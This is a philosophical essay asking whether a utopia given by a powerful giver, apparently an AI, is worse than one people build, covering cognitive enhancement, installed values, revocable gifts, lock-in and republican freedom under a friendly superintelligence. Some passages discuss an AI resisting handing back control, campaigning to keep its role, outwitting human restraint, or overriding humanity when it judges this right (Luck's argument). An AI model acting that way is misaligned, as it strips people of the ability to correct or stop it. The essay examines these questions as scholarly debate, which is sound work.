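A giver could also improve people's minds and leave everything else to them. Suppose it sharpens everyone's memory and reasoning, makes people more persistent, and then departs for good. Over the next century, people cure their diseases, end their wars and write a constitution themselves. For the two worlds to be alike, people in the built world must end up with equally good minds, perhaps after centuries of better food and schooling.

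People who are given enhanced minds have plenty left to do, and they understand what they achieve because they worked it out themselves. If something still seems missing, it is presumably because their ability came from someone else. How much that matters may depend on how the giver improved them.

### From a tutor to a rebuilt mind

Suppose a chemist has spent years failing to find a drug for the parasite. If the giver tutors her, she can question every method it teaches and reject any that don't convince her, so all of her new skill has passed through her own judgement.

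A pill that keeps her alert gives her no such control over what happens in her brain. But the pill gives her no knowledge of chemistry, and she still comes up with every idea that leads to the drug.

An implant that enlarges the chemist's working memory is like a stronger pill, because she still has to do the reasoning. An implant that supplies answers is different. In *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, Carter and Pritchard describe a man called Chip who has an implant he doesn't know about. Whenever he wonders which way he is facing, the implant gives him a correct belief, but he has no idea why he is always right. If the drug's formula came to the chemist this way, she would have to test it as she would a stranger's suggestion, and the discovery would hardly be hers.

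The giver could also rebuild her mind so thoroughly that she reasons in ways she could not have followed before. Whether the discovery is hers then depends on whether she is still the same person, a question that Nozick's transformation machine also raises. The same question applies to whole peoples. If rebuilding everyone's minds cut them off from their ancestors, they would be a new people, and the utopia would be their own work rather than that of humanity as it was before the gift.

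### The charge of hollow achievement

In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush objects to some uses of biotechnology to improve healthy people, with sport as its main example. The Council argues that we care about who did something and how they did it, as well as the result. A man on roller skates moves faster than a runner, but he isn't running. Training improves an ability by using it, and athletes can see how their practice leads to the improvement. A drug or an inserted gene improves the ability by means unrelated to its use, and the athlete plays little part. The Council concludes that "personal achievements impersonally achieved are not truly the achievements of persons".

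Critics of enhancement call such successes hollow achievements, meaning that they lack some of their usual value. The Council allows exceptions. A drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hands is not cheating, because it isn't the source of the surgeon's skill, and someone who stays alert on Ritalin still does the learning. It is much more doubtful that someone would know physics after downloading a textbook into chips in their brain. By these standards, the chemist keeps most of her achievement if she takes the pill, but very little of it if an implant supplies the answers.

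The contrast between training and drugs is less sharp than the Council suggests. A runner can feel practice working, but much of the improvement happens while she sleeps, through mechanisms few runners could describe. If not knowing how one's muscles grow made an achievement hollow, most athletic achievements would be hollow.

### Sandel and the giftedness of life

Michael Sandel, a member of the Council, also thinks that enhancement reduces what people can take credit for. If a baseball player hits 70 home runs with the help of steroids, our admiration shifts from the player to his pharmacist. In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, Sandel (2002) adds the extreme case of a bionic athlete whose achievements would really be his inventor's, because computer chips make him hit a home run off every pitch in the strike zone.

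Sandel worries more about the drive to master nature, including human nature, than about whether enhanced people's achievements count. He also worries that people will forget the giftedness of life, by which he means that our talents are "not wholly our own doing".

Sandel is therefore an awkward ally for anyone who wants humanity to be the author of its world. He thinks people should appreciate good things they didn't bring about, whereas the objector thinks a utopia is worse if humanity didn't bring it about. A people that turned down every gift so it could take credit for everything would have the attitude Sandel dislikes.

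Sandel would probably still oppose the AI's gift, because he values gifts that nobody planned. He wants parents to have what the theologian William May calls an "openness to the unbidden", and thinks that parents who design a child show hubris even if they take no freedom away from the child. A giver that redesigned everyone's mind would be rather like those parents. However, this objection is about the attitude of the giver, or of whoever asked for the gift, and does not show that the world the enhanced people go on to build is any worse. Kamm (2006), in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement*, asks whether a desire for mastery could make enhancement itself impermissible. Giftedness is also a poor guide to what people should change, since, as the President's Council on Bioethics points out, nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria.

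### Unearned talent and credit for success

Nobody earns their natural talent either. Sandel (2004) uses this fact in *The Case Against Perfection* to argue against the complaint that enhanced athletes would have an unfair advantage, since some athletes have always had better genes than others. It also counts against the charge that enhanced people's achievements are hollow. If a chemist born with a superb memory deserves credit for the drug she develops, it is hard to see why a chemist whose memory was enhanced to the same level at thirty deserves none.

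The President's Council on Bioethics answers that natural gifts are part of who someone is, while enhancement gives people "new and foreign gifts". But suppose the chemist's daughter inherits the improved memory. She has never had any other, so it can't be foreign to her. A reader who gives the daughter full credit for her discoveries but denies it to her mother objects to altering people who already exist. That objection would cover only the first generation, and most of the people who built the utopia would be born later.

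Carter and Pritchard offer a more general test, on which an achievement is a success primarily creditable to the person's own ability. Suppose a skilled archer shoots, but a dog catches the arrow in mid-air and drops it in the bullseye. She has hit the target and shown skill, but hitting it isn't her achievement. It would be her achievement if the dog had jumped and just missed the arrow. They call an achievement strong if it takes great skill or overcomes a serious obstacle, and weak otherwise. Raising one's arm is normally a weak achievement, but a strong one if somebody is holding the arm down. Bradford, by contrast, counts only difficult successes as achievements.

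On this account, an enhanced ability can still earn credit if it is reliable and properly integrated with the rest of the person's thinking. Chip's implant is reliable, but it doesn't fit with anything he understands about how he forms beliefs. Carter and Pritchard's clearest case of a creditable success is Moddy, who takes the drug modafinil, concentrates for a bit longer than usual and solves a maths problem she would otherwise have given up on. The pill would not have helped an unskilled mathematician much, so Moddy's success is still largely due to her mathematical skill. Carter and Pritchard add that people who find their usual puzzles easier will probably try harder ones, so one strong achievement would replace another.

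The possibility that enhanced people will pursue harder goals complicates the comparison between the two worlds. If they build the same utopia as everyone else, the work will be easier for them, so on Bradford's account they may achieve less. If they aim higher until the work is just as hard, they will build a better utopia, and the two worlds will no longer match. One solution is to give the enhanced people a worse start, with poorer soil and a more harmful parasite, so that building the same utopia takes them the same effort. If a reader still ranks their world lower, the reason can't be that their work was easier.

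The giver does not necessarily deserve most of the credit, even if people could not have built this world so soon without it, because what explains a success depends on what we compare it with. Compared with people who have ordinary minds, the builders succeeded because of the gift. But suppose the giver enhanced two peoples equally, and one built a utopia while the other spent the century quarrelling. The gift cannot explain that difference, but the choices each people made presumably can.

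Carter and Pritchard also defend devices outside the body, such as Google Glass, which surgeons use to watch a patient's vital signs during an operation. They argue that a device integrated closely enough with someone's thinking may count as part of that person's mind. They don't try to prove this theory of the mind, but point out that critics of enhancement make the highly controversial assumption that enhancement won't work this way. *Not Extended, but Enhanced* objects that relying on the theory leaves some enhancers unprotected, and proposes applying the integration requirement to changes inside the head as well. Radoilska (2010), in *An aristotelian approach to cognitive enhancement*, is more sceptical, and distinguishes actions merely attributable to someone from those creditable to them. She argues that enhancement weakens people's autonomy as thinkers to the extent that it rules out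 credit.

### Smart pills before an exam

People who disapprove of enhancement may care more about fairness than about whether achievements are hollow. In *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable*, Faber, Savulescu and Douglas (2016) re-analysed the answers of 94 Americans who said they had never used drugs to improve their thinking. Participants had read online about Alex, a student who takes prescription "smart pills" while preparing for his exams, and then rated several statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The researchers reversed the scores for two statements, on whether Alex deserves praise and whether such drugs are acceptable, so that higher numbers always meant more disapproval.

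| Judgement | Average rating | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking such drugs is unacceptable | 4.70 | 59% | 31% |
| It is unfair or cheating | 4.70 | 60% | 28% |
| Doing well would be a hollow achievement | 4.15 | 46% | 41% |
| Alex would not deserve praise | 3.76 | 33% | 51% |

Differences in how unfair people found the pills accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in how unacceptable they found them. Adding hollowness and desert raised this only to 39 per cent, and the increase was not statistically significant. Hollowness predicted disapproval on its own, but people who called the achievement hollow also tended to call it unfair.

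This evidence against hollowness is weaker than it looks. With unfairness and desert held fixed, people who scored one standard deviation higher on hollowness scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher on unacceptability, with a margin of error from roughly −0.10 to 0.48. That range includes 0.41, the estimate for unfairness, so hollowness could matter just as much. The three judgements were also closely correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate in such a small sample. Faber and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people disapprove of the pills because the pills seem unfair, or call them unfair because they already disapprove.

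People can also think Alex deserves praise, but less than a student who took nothing. *Enhancement and desert* describes another experiment by Faber and collaborators, in which participants read about someone who completed a demanding mental task with or without a drug. They gave the person less credit, and thought the success less deserved, when the person had taken the drug.

An exam is a poor model for a utopia because the pills could give Alex an advantage over his classmates. If the giver improves everyone equally, nobody gains an advantage, so a reader who still dislikes the gift needs a reason other than unfairness. The Council expects some unease to remain even with equal access. Researchers could test this with versions of the case in which Alex's whole class takes the pills, or in which he works alone on a disease that nobody else is studying. They should also ask how valuable his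 success is, because someone could think it acceptable to take the pills and still find the result hollow.

### When the gift changes what people value

In the hardest version of this gift, the giver also changes people's values. Suppose the giver makes everyone care more about peace and less about national glory. People then spend a century building a world that suits their new values, and when historians ask about the change, nearly everyone is grateful for it.

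The enhanced people's work is as difficult and competent as before, so it is still an achievement. Nobody forces them to do anything. But if the giver who enhanced their minds had strengthened their love of glory instead, they would have built monuments and armies just as skilfully and sincerely. A people can therefore deserve credit for building its world even though someone else chose the direction it took, and collective self-authorship is supposed to include choosing that direction.

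Better reasoning might have led people to give up national glory anyway, so the story should have two versions, one in which the giver improves only people's reasoning and another in which it changes only their values. A reader who objects only to the second is probably not objecting to enhancement in general.

People's later gratitude cannot settle whether changing their values was good for them. Sandel imagines altering hens so that they no longer want to roam and are content in small cages. The hens might well suffer less, which a hedonist would count as an improvement. But their contentment doesn't show that a cage is a good place for a hen, because they would be just as content if it were a terrible one.

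Probability theory makes the same point more exactly. People's approval changes the odds that the gift was good as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(approval if good) ÷ P(approval if bad)

If the giver can make 99 per cent of people approve of any values it installs, good or bad, their approval doesn't change the odds that the values are good. But if 90 per cent of pupils are later glad of a good education and 30 per cent are glad of a bad one, a pupil's approval triples the odds that the education was good. These figures are invented, but they suggest why it matters that pupils can argue with a tutor. If pupils can reject bad teaching, their approval is some evidence that the teaching was good.

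Asking people beforehand doesn't settle the matter either. A nation devoted to glory would refuse to become peaceful, but its citizens learned that devotion from parents and schools they did not choose. Perhaps the giver should leave them alone because they refused, but their refusal doesn't show that they would be worse off with different values.

Letting people reverse the gift does little good if the gift removes their wish to reverse it. A temporary change would be more informative. If the old values returned after a year, people could compare the two sets of values from memory, much as Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are those who have experienced both. They would not be neutral, because someone who loves glory again may remember the peaceful year as an embarrassing infatuation. But if they still approved of the change after the year ended, their approval would count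 for something, because they would no longer have the values the giver had installed.

Changing people gradually, with their consent at each step, protects them less than it seems to. A people's political concerns might be 90 per cent liberty and 10 per cent comfort. Each year the giver offers to shift one percentage point from liberty to comfort, and each year people accept because one point seems trivial. After eighty years the proportions have reversed. Everyone agreed to every step, but the people who accepted the first would have been horrified by the result. It would help to ask people each year about the total change since the beginning as well as the next point, and to let some keep their original values so that they could argue with the rest.

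The values of people in the built world will change too, perhaps in ways that would have appalled the founders. After three centuries, these people will probably approve of themselves as well. Their approval is slightly better evidence that their values are good, because argument and experience helped to change their minds, although fashion and propaganda did too. If the giver had produced the same values, a reader who still preferred the built world would have to think it matters that people changed one another's minds.

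## Gifts that can be undone

Suppose the giver takes over a country's hospitals, courts and power grid and runs them extremely well, but leaves everyone's values alone. In one version the arrangement is permanent, while in another a majority of citizens can vote to end it at any time, and the giver will hand everything back. The two gifts are otherwise equally good and safe. Someone who hates the permanent gift but doesn't much mind the other is probably worried about losing control, not about who made the hospitals so good.

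This comparison doesn't work for some gifts. It would be wrong to bring malaria back after the giver had cured it, and people can't unlearn what a physics textbook taught them. Even with hospitals, ending the arrangement wouldn't return the country to how it was before, because people will have trained, moved house and retired expecting it to last. The comparison works best for institutions and services, which people can replace with their own.

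### The right to leave and the means to do it

A gift is revocable if its recipients have both the right and the practical ability to undo it. It also matters whether they could bear the consequences. Suppose the law lets citizens take back the hospitals on a year's notice. Thirty years later they still have that right, but they can no longer run the hospitals themselves, because the medical schools have closed for lack of students and the last human surgeon has retired.

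Now suppose they had kept the medical schools open. Their doctors could take over next year but would be much worse than the giver, and 50,000 more patients would die in the first decade. People would then have the right and the ability to undo the gift, but hardly anyone would vote to do it.

The loss of a country's institutions can be harder to see than the loss of its skills. A parliament that has not written a budget for thirty years may still meet, but with no officials who know where the money goes and no opposition with a rival plan. If it voted to take back control of the public finances, it would have nobody to run them.

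Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent AI with a limited constitutional role, which human institutions can override and must periodically reauthorise. Rost argues that a formal power to override the AI is not enough if people can't use it in practice. Legislators can leave interest rates to a central bank partly because their own economists can tell them how well it is doing, and partly because they can change its mandate and occasionally do. They would find it much harder to judge or overrule an agent far more capable than themselves.

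People could lose this capacity without anyone taking it from them. Rost describes how legislatures that see the AI doing well at one task may sensibly give it another, leaving human institutions with less and less to do. Each step is democratic, but nobody votes on the combined effect, as with the yearly shift from liberty to comfort.

Part of Rost's argument depends on the AI being able to resist giving up control. If the AI always hands over control when asked, people don't have to defeat it, so they need only enough skill to run the hospitals themselves and enough judgement to know when they should.

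### What the power to undo a gift is worth

Economists studying conservation worked out the value of being able to change one's mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed the complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. Fisher (1997) restates their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In this version, someone can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, but development is irreversible. No one knows whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved until the start of the second period.

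An owner who ignores the coming information picks whichever use looks better on average. An owner who waits can pick whichever use turns out to be better. The option value is the difference between the two:

option value = expected value of the best choice − best expected value

It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on disliking risk.

A gift that people can undo has the same structure. Suppose a gift has a 0.8 chance of being worth 100 and a 0.2 chance of being worth −100, while life without it is worth 0. If it is permanent, its expected value is

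0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60

If people can always undo a bad gift, the −100 becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 80, so the option to undo a gift is worth 20. If undoing works only half the time, people are stuck with a bad gift in 10 per cent of cases, and the expected value is 70.

The cost of leaving can be added to the same sum.

| What people can do about a bad gift | Expected value |
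|---|---|
| Undo it at no cost | 80 |
| Undo it at a cost of 30 | 74 |
| Undo it half the time, at no cost | 70 |
| Undo it at a cost of more than 100 | 60 |
| Nothing, though the law says they may | 60 |

If people would lose more than 100 in the process of leaving, they are better off staying even in the bad case, so the gift is worth no more than a permanent one. The same is true if they have a legal right to leave but no practical way to do so.

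People also have to notice that the gift is bad. Fisher points out that postponing a decision is valuable only if one learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says that this kind of value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If people recognised a bad gift only half the time, and could then undo it only half the time, the gift in the example would be worth 65.

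Voters might also undo a good gift by mistake. Fisher's owner never does this, because the uncertainty is gone by the second period, but voters can be misled. If undoing a gift had no drawbacks of its own but voters wrongly rejected one good gift in four, the expected value would fall from 80 to 60, the same as for a permanent gift.

Fisher's owner keeps the option open by waiting, and people could also put off accepting the gift. But a trial they can really end is better than a delay. If they can find out what the gift is like only by living with it, they learn nothing by waiting, and they go without good hospitals in the meantime.

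This gives people a reason to prefer a revocable gift even if they don't care about control or authorship. We can remove that reason by guaranteeing that the gift is good, so the option to undo it has no value. A reader who still wants that option may value control for its own sake, or may suspect that people's grandchildren will want something different, which brings the uncertainty back. To rule that out, we would also have to stipulate that nobody will ever want to leave, but then it is hard to care about the right to undo the gift.

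### Paying to stay in charge

Experiments suggest that many people care about control for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had participants either keep a decision or delegate it to someone whose interests might differ from theirs. The researchers found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping and delegating. Later they offered the same participants lotteries with the same chances and payoffs as those two options, but with no decision attached.

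If participants cared only about money, they would value the two lotteries equally. If someone valued the delegation lottery at 12 and the control lottery at 10, for example, they would be giving up 2 just to make the decision themselves. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefits.

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner answering a quiz question correctly, and separately estimated the chances of each. If they had cared only about money, their estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings for control.

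Overconfidence can't explain that gap, because the comparison uses participants' own estimates, however inflated. In the working-paper version of *The Control Premium*, which compares participants with people who have accurate beliefs, overconfidence explains some of the difference, but a preference for control is the only explanation for 34 per cent of it.

A power to undo a gift may not satisfy this preference. People who bet on themselves in the quiz also had to answer the question, so they were paying to depend on their own efforts, not for a veto over someone else's. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tried to separate the desires for power, independence from others and self-reliance in experiments in France and Japan. Only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. If people want self-reliance, the right to dismiss an excellent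 provider of hospitals gives them little of it.

*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2020) describes an experiment that is closer to the two utopias because the result is the same with or without help. About 20 per cent of participants rejected help they didn't need and insisted on their own solution to a problem, although this cost them something. One of their motives seems to have been a preference for having "authored" the solution themselves. They weren't trying to show the helper that they could solve the problem.

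This is some evidence that people care about authorship even when the outcome is fixed. But four in five did not reject the help, and those who did already had a solution of their own, unlike people who are offered a gifted utopia.

### Liking what one cannot return

People may enjoy something less if they can return it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice.

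The researchers measured the later feelings of about two dozen students. Those who couldn't swap the print they had kept grew fonder of it than those who could. Other students, who only predicted their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference. Only one student asked to swap.

Students who knew their choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so in a second study Gilbert and Ebert waited until people had chosen before telling them whether they could change their minds. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites to take home. Fifteen minutes later, 29 of them ranked the posters again. Those whose choice was final moved their poster up by about 0.7 of a place on average, while those who could exchange theirs within a month hardly changed their ranking. When the researchers described this study to another 89 students,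 66.3 per cent said they would rather be in the group that could exchange.

Gilbert and Ebert think people keep checking a thing for faults while they can still return it, and start looking for its good side once they are stuck with it. The groups in their studies were small and the stakes were trivial, so we can't tell how large the effect would be for a whole society. Gilbert and Ebert also say being able to change one's mind may be well worth having when a choice could turn out to be a dreadful mistake, as a civilisation's choice clearly could.

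If the effect carries over, citizens with a permanent gift might be happier than citizens who vote on it every few years. Their happiness would be a real benefit, but it would be poor evidence that the gift was good, as would the gratitude of people whose values the giver had changed. Citizens who can still leave have a reason to look for faults, and what they find is useful to everyone.

### Approving a gift and being its author

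Someone might argue that a people makes a gift its own by keeping it. If citizens could repeal the giver's constitution at any time and choose not to, it is in force because of them. This idea of ratification has some merit. A gardener who could fell an old oak but keeps it and designs the lawn around it is the author of a garden with an oak in it, even though she didn't grow the tree.

But she is the author of the garden only because she designed the rest of it. If she had received the whole garden and decided not to dig it up, we would say only that she approved of it. Citizens who vote to keep or reject a finished constitution answer one question, whereas the people who wrote it had to settle thousands. Choosing among a thousand finished constitutions would involve citizens more, since they would have to compare them, but other people would still have written every clause.

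A choice between only two options can still be important. A vote on whether to go to war may shape a country more than all its laws. By keeping a gift, people can take responsibility for what happens from then on. It would be fair to blame them for keeping a bad constitution that they could easily have replaced, but they still didn't write it.

Japan's constitution is a partial example. American officials drafted it in about a week in February 1946, during the occupation. The Japanese parliament debated and altered the draft, and the constitution took effect the following year. It can be amended if two-thirds of each house and a majority in a referendum agree, but nobody amended it in its first seventy-five years. Some Japanese people now regard it as their own, and others still call it imposed.

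The long absence of amendments can't settle this dispute. It might mean that people approved of the constitution, or only that two-thirds of both houses rarely agree. Even universal approval would be a reason to keep the constitution and would not change who drafted it. If people have since made it theirs, they more likely did so through decades of arguing about it, interpreting it in court and building a political life around it. They could have done all that work even if amendment had been impossible.

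The power to undo a gift therefore gives people present control, which they already have in both the built world and the given one. A reader who still thinks the built world is better may be thinking of how each world began, or of whether anyone agreed to the gift, and a later right to refuse it doesn't change either fact.

### People who inherit the cost of leaving

People born long after the gift arrived may have the same right to refuse it as their great-grandparents did, but find it much harder to do so. Suppose leaving sets people back 10 points at first, while there are still plenty of doctors and judges, and this loss grows by 3 per cent a year as they retire. In the earlier example, the power to undo the gift is worth 18 points at the beginning, because leaving a bad gift makes people 90 points better off. After 78 years, the loss from leaving passes 100 points and the power is worth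 nothing. This is lock-in, in which people can no longer leave an arrangement even if it is bad for them, and it can happen without anyone forbidding them to leave.

The growing burden of leaving also weakens the argument from ratification. Keeping a gift shows only that people don't think the benefits of leaving would outweigh the burden. When the burden is 10, staying is fairly strong evidence that they approve of the gift. When it is 110, they would stay even if the gift were worth −100, so staying is almost no evidence of what they think of it. The first generation may have ratified the gift by keeping it, but its descendants can't.

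By then the gift will have worked for 78 years, so people will have much less reason to leave because of hidden flaws. But they may still have reason to leave if their circumstances or values have changed.

People can also be locked into a world their own society made. If their grandparents designed their city for cars, they may find it as expensive to change as a city they were given. A fair comparison has to make the given world and the self-made one equally hard to leave. This may be difficult to imagine, because people who run their own hospitals keep their skills by going to work. A reader who doesn't notice this will probably assume that the given world is harder to leave, and may then mistake a fear of lock-in for a concern about authorship.

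In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, roughly the time in which half the adults alive at its adoption would have died. He thought that letting each generation repeal the laws it disliked was not equivalent, because factions and private interests could stop a majority from doing so. Madison answered that later generations also inherit improvements, for which they may fairly owe something, and that a government which kept expiring would be unstable.

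### Gifts that expire unless people renew them

In *Better Futures*, an essay series for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) makes a related case for explicitly temporary commitments. He finds them especially attractive for decisions that people don't yet have the wisdom to make well, such as what rights to give AIs, how to use the resources of space, and perhaps how to govern a national or international project to build AI as capable as people. Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. The satellite organisation Intelsat began under interim agreements, and MacAskill says this helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

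He acknowledges that people might spend huge amounts of resources competing for influence each time an agreement came up for renewal. A giver that wanted to stay could do the same, and it would probably be better at campaigning than anyone else.

MacAskill argues mainly from option value, because he wants people to be able to correct their mistakes. He says in a footnote that the series does not discuss whether a great future has to come about through a good process. Someone who cares about collective self-authorship can accept his advice for a further reason. People have to decide whether to keep a gift that lapses unless they renew it, whereas they can keep one that continues until somebody ends it for a century without thinking about it.

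An expiry date doesn't guarantee that people will be able to refuse a renewal. Rome appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and Cincinnatus is supposed to have resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. Rost attributes the arrangement's success to the limited gap in ability between a dictator and everyone else, and to the community's power to punish one who stayed on. If a society's last surgeon had retired, its citizens would have to renew the giver's contract when it expired.

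They could avoid this by practising. Each year a different region might run its own hospitals and courts for a few months, with the giver ready to step in. Some patients would get worse care, and the region would have to agree to that. But the country would keep its surgeons and judges, and leaving would stay about as hard as it was at the start. People would also learn how much better the giver was at this work, so they would know what they were turning down when they voted to renew.

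## Life under a kind giver with unchecked power

The right to undo a gift is worth little unless the giver respects it. Suppose a giver stays permanently, runs the hospitals and courts superbly, and has never overruled a vote, but is so much more capable than people that nobody could stop it from overruling one. Some philosophers would say that people in this world are not free, even though they all do as they please.

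### The slave of a kindly master

Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) traces this idea of freedom to ancient Rome. The Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, who depended on a master's will. A kindly master might let a slave come and go for years without giving him an order, but he was still a slave because he could do so only while the master allowed it. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Pettit said that for the Romans, having a boss made someone unfree. Philosophers call the absence of such a master republican freedom, after the Roman republic rather than any modern party.

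The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) quotes the three conditions for domination that Pettit set out in 1997. One agent must be able to interfere with another, to do so arbitrarily, and to affect choices that the other could otherwise make. Interference includes more than force. A giver could keep people from reading a newspaper by closing it, fining its readers, or convincing them that it had gone out of business. The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, choosing one's friends and moving house.

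"Arbitrary" means unchecked here, so a power can be arbitrary even if its holder always has good reasons for using it. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) borrows an example from Pettit. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. If he asks for the key that evening and she refuses, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because he set the terms. If she could keep it for a week because she thought that would be good for him, she would dominate him, even if she were right. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", which suits the example better.

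A state interferes with people when it taxes them or sends them to prison. It can do so without dominating them if they can effectively contest its decisions in elections, in the courts, in the press and on the streets. Suppose a government decides to build a prison next to someone's house. Pettit asks whether she has good reason to think that this was just tough luck, and not necessarily a sign of hostility towards her. A kind giver might choose the same site after much more careful thought, but nothing would stop it if it ever did want to spite her.

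Nobody can have complete protection from everyone else, so Pettit proposes the eyeball test to decide how much is enough. Under this test, people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on anyone's power to interfere. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a slave fails it even if he stares defiantly at his master, and shyness alone doesn't make a free citizen fail. People can have a master without knowing it, although the master must know he has the power.

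### Whether a master who never interferes takes anything away

Republicans think it absurd to say that a slave is free if his master leaves him alone. The main rival view is that freedom is the absence of interference, which seems to imply that such a slave is free. Moen explains that in the strictest version of this view, defended by Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, people are free to do whatever nobody prevents them from doing.

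Carter and Kramer can explain much of what is wrong with the slave's situation without accepting the republican view. The slave may be able to travel or to stop flattering his master, but not both, because a master who no longer felt flattered would keep him at home. The master's power therefore removes that combination of actions, even if he never uses it. The master might also change his mind. If there is a 5 per cent chance that he will forbid a journey, the slave has a little less freedom to travel than someone with no master. Carter argues that, for reasons like these, the difference between the two ideas of freedom doesn't matter when we judge how free people are.

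Republicans answer that this view makes it too easy for slaves to become free. It implies that a slave is almost as free as anyone else if he is so charming that his master will almost certainly never interfere. Pettit thinks that nobody can become free by pleasing the powerful. In his view, a slave can object both to the chance that his master will interfere and to being in his master's power. The second objection remains however small that chance becomes.

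A gifted utopia separates these two reasons if its giver doesn't require flattery and is guaranteed never to interfere. By Carter and Kramer's standard, people there are as free as they would be if the giver did not exist, but by Pettit's standard they have a master. The story of the kindly slave-owner does little to settle which standard is right, because part of the reader's reaction may be fear for the slave. Any actual slave-owner might have lost his temper, sold his slaves or died and left them to a crueller son.

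### Why a friendly superintelligence would still be a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have since asked how to ensure that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking, would be friendly. Sparrow thinks this is the wrong question. A dog with a kind owner may go anywhere in the house, but only as long as the owner allows it. People who lived beside a friendly superintelligence would be in the same position, and on Pettit's account of freedom they would be unfree.

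Sparrow argues that a friendly AI with unchecked power would be a dictator even if it acted only in people's interests. A drinker's friend may judge his health better than he does, but that does not give the drinker any control over her. Power used for people's benefit is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

A more modest AI would ask people what they wanted and then find the best way to achieve it, like a civil service carrying out a parliament's decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks listening isn't enough. A government must also justify its actions to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could outwit any attempt to restrain it. If so, people would have a formal say but no practical power to override the AI.

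The most difficult case for Sparrow is an AI built never to want to harm anyone, which he admits stretches republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks that people would have a master, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. To be free, they would need an AI that could not act against their interests, presumably because its design meant it could never want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build this, and wonders whether a machine with such limited desires would count as an agent. Permanently fixing the machine's idea of people's interests would also be dangerous, since that idea might be wrong.

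Simpson notes that, for Pettit, a check inside a powerful agent's mind protects others only if it makes the agent unable to interfere, as a phobia would. A giver with an incurable horror of interfering would therefore leave people free, while one that refrained because it thought interference wrong would dominate them. It is hard to see why being unable to want to interfere should make so much difference. Most people would probably rather live beside the giver with a conscience. Pettit could say that they would be safer or in better company but no freer, though this makes republican freedom seem less important.

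Sparrow also applies the eyeball test, arguing that people could never meet a superintelligence as an equal. They would have reason to pander to it, as pets do, in case it stopped treating them well, and worrying about how it might react would make it hard to plan. This convincingly describes life with a giver who might turn nasty. It applies less well to the guaranteed giver, since people would have nothing to fear and nothing to gain by pandering. If life under that giver still fails the test, it must be because people would have reason to defer, and it is not obvious why they would.

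### Should we hope that God doesn't exist?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow by applying his argument to God. Luck reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, because it would dominate them.
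4. People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

If we replace "a friendly superintelligence" with "God", the argument concludes that people should hope there is no God. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would also be perfectly good, since it would know what was best and no irrational impulse could stop it from doing it.

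Everything Sparrow says about the AI seems true of God as well. God would act for people's good, but they would have no control over this. God might listen to them, but they could never overthrow God, and they could hardly look God in the eye as an equal. Even if God never intervened, being able to do so would be enough for domination. A perfectly good being also can't have immoral desires, yet few people conclude that God is not an agent. Luck takes this as a reason to doubt Sparrow's suggestion that an AI with similar limits might not be an agent.

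Many people, including some who don't believe in God, hope that God exists. They have to reject one of the premises, and Luck recommends the first. Suppose a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and people decide to protect their luxuries by attacking every alien civilisation that might threaten them. If the AI can't act against humanity's interests, humans destroy or enslave all other intelligent life. If it can, it stops them before the attack. The second future is better, even though it is the only one in which people have a master.

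Luck concludes that people should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them when that would be right. This does not justify constant interference. It would be right to stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not to overrule one who scolds a child a little too harshly. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children because children could not otherwise have intimacy and proper care. Gheaus wants this power to involve as little domination as possible. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes acceptable, not that adults resemble children.

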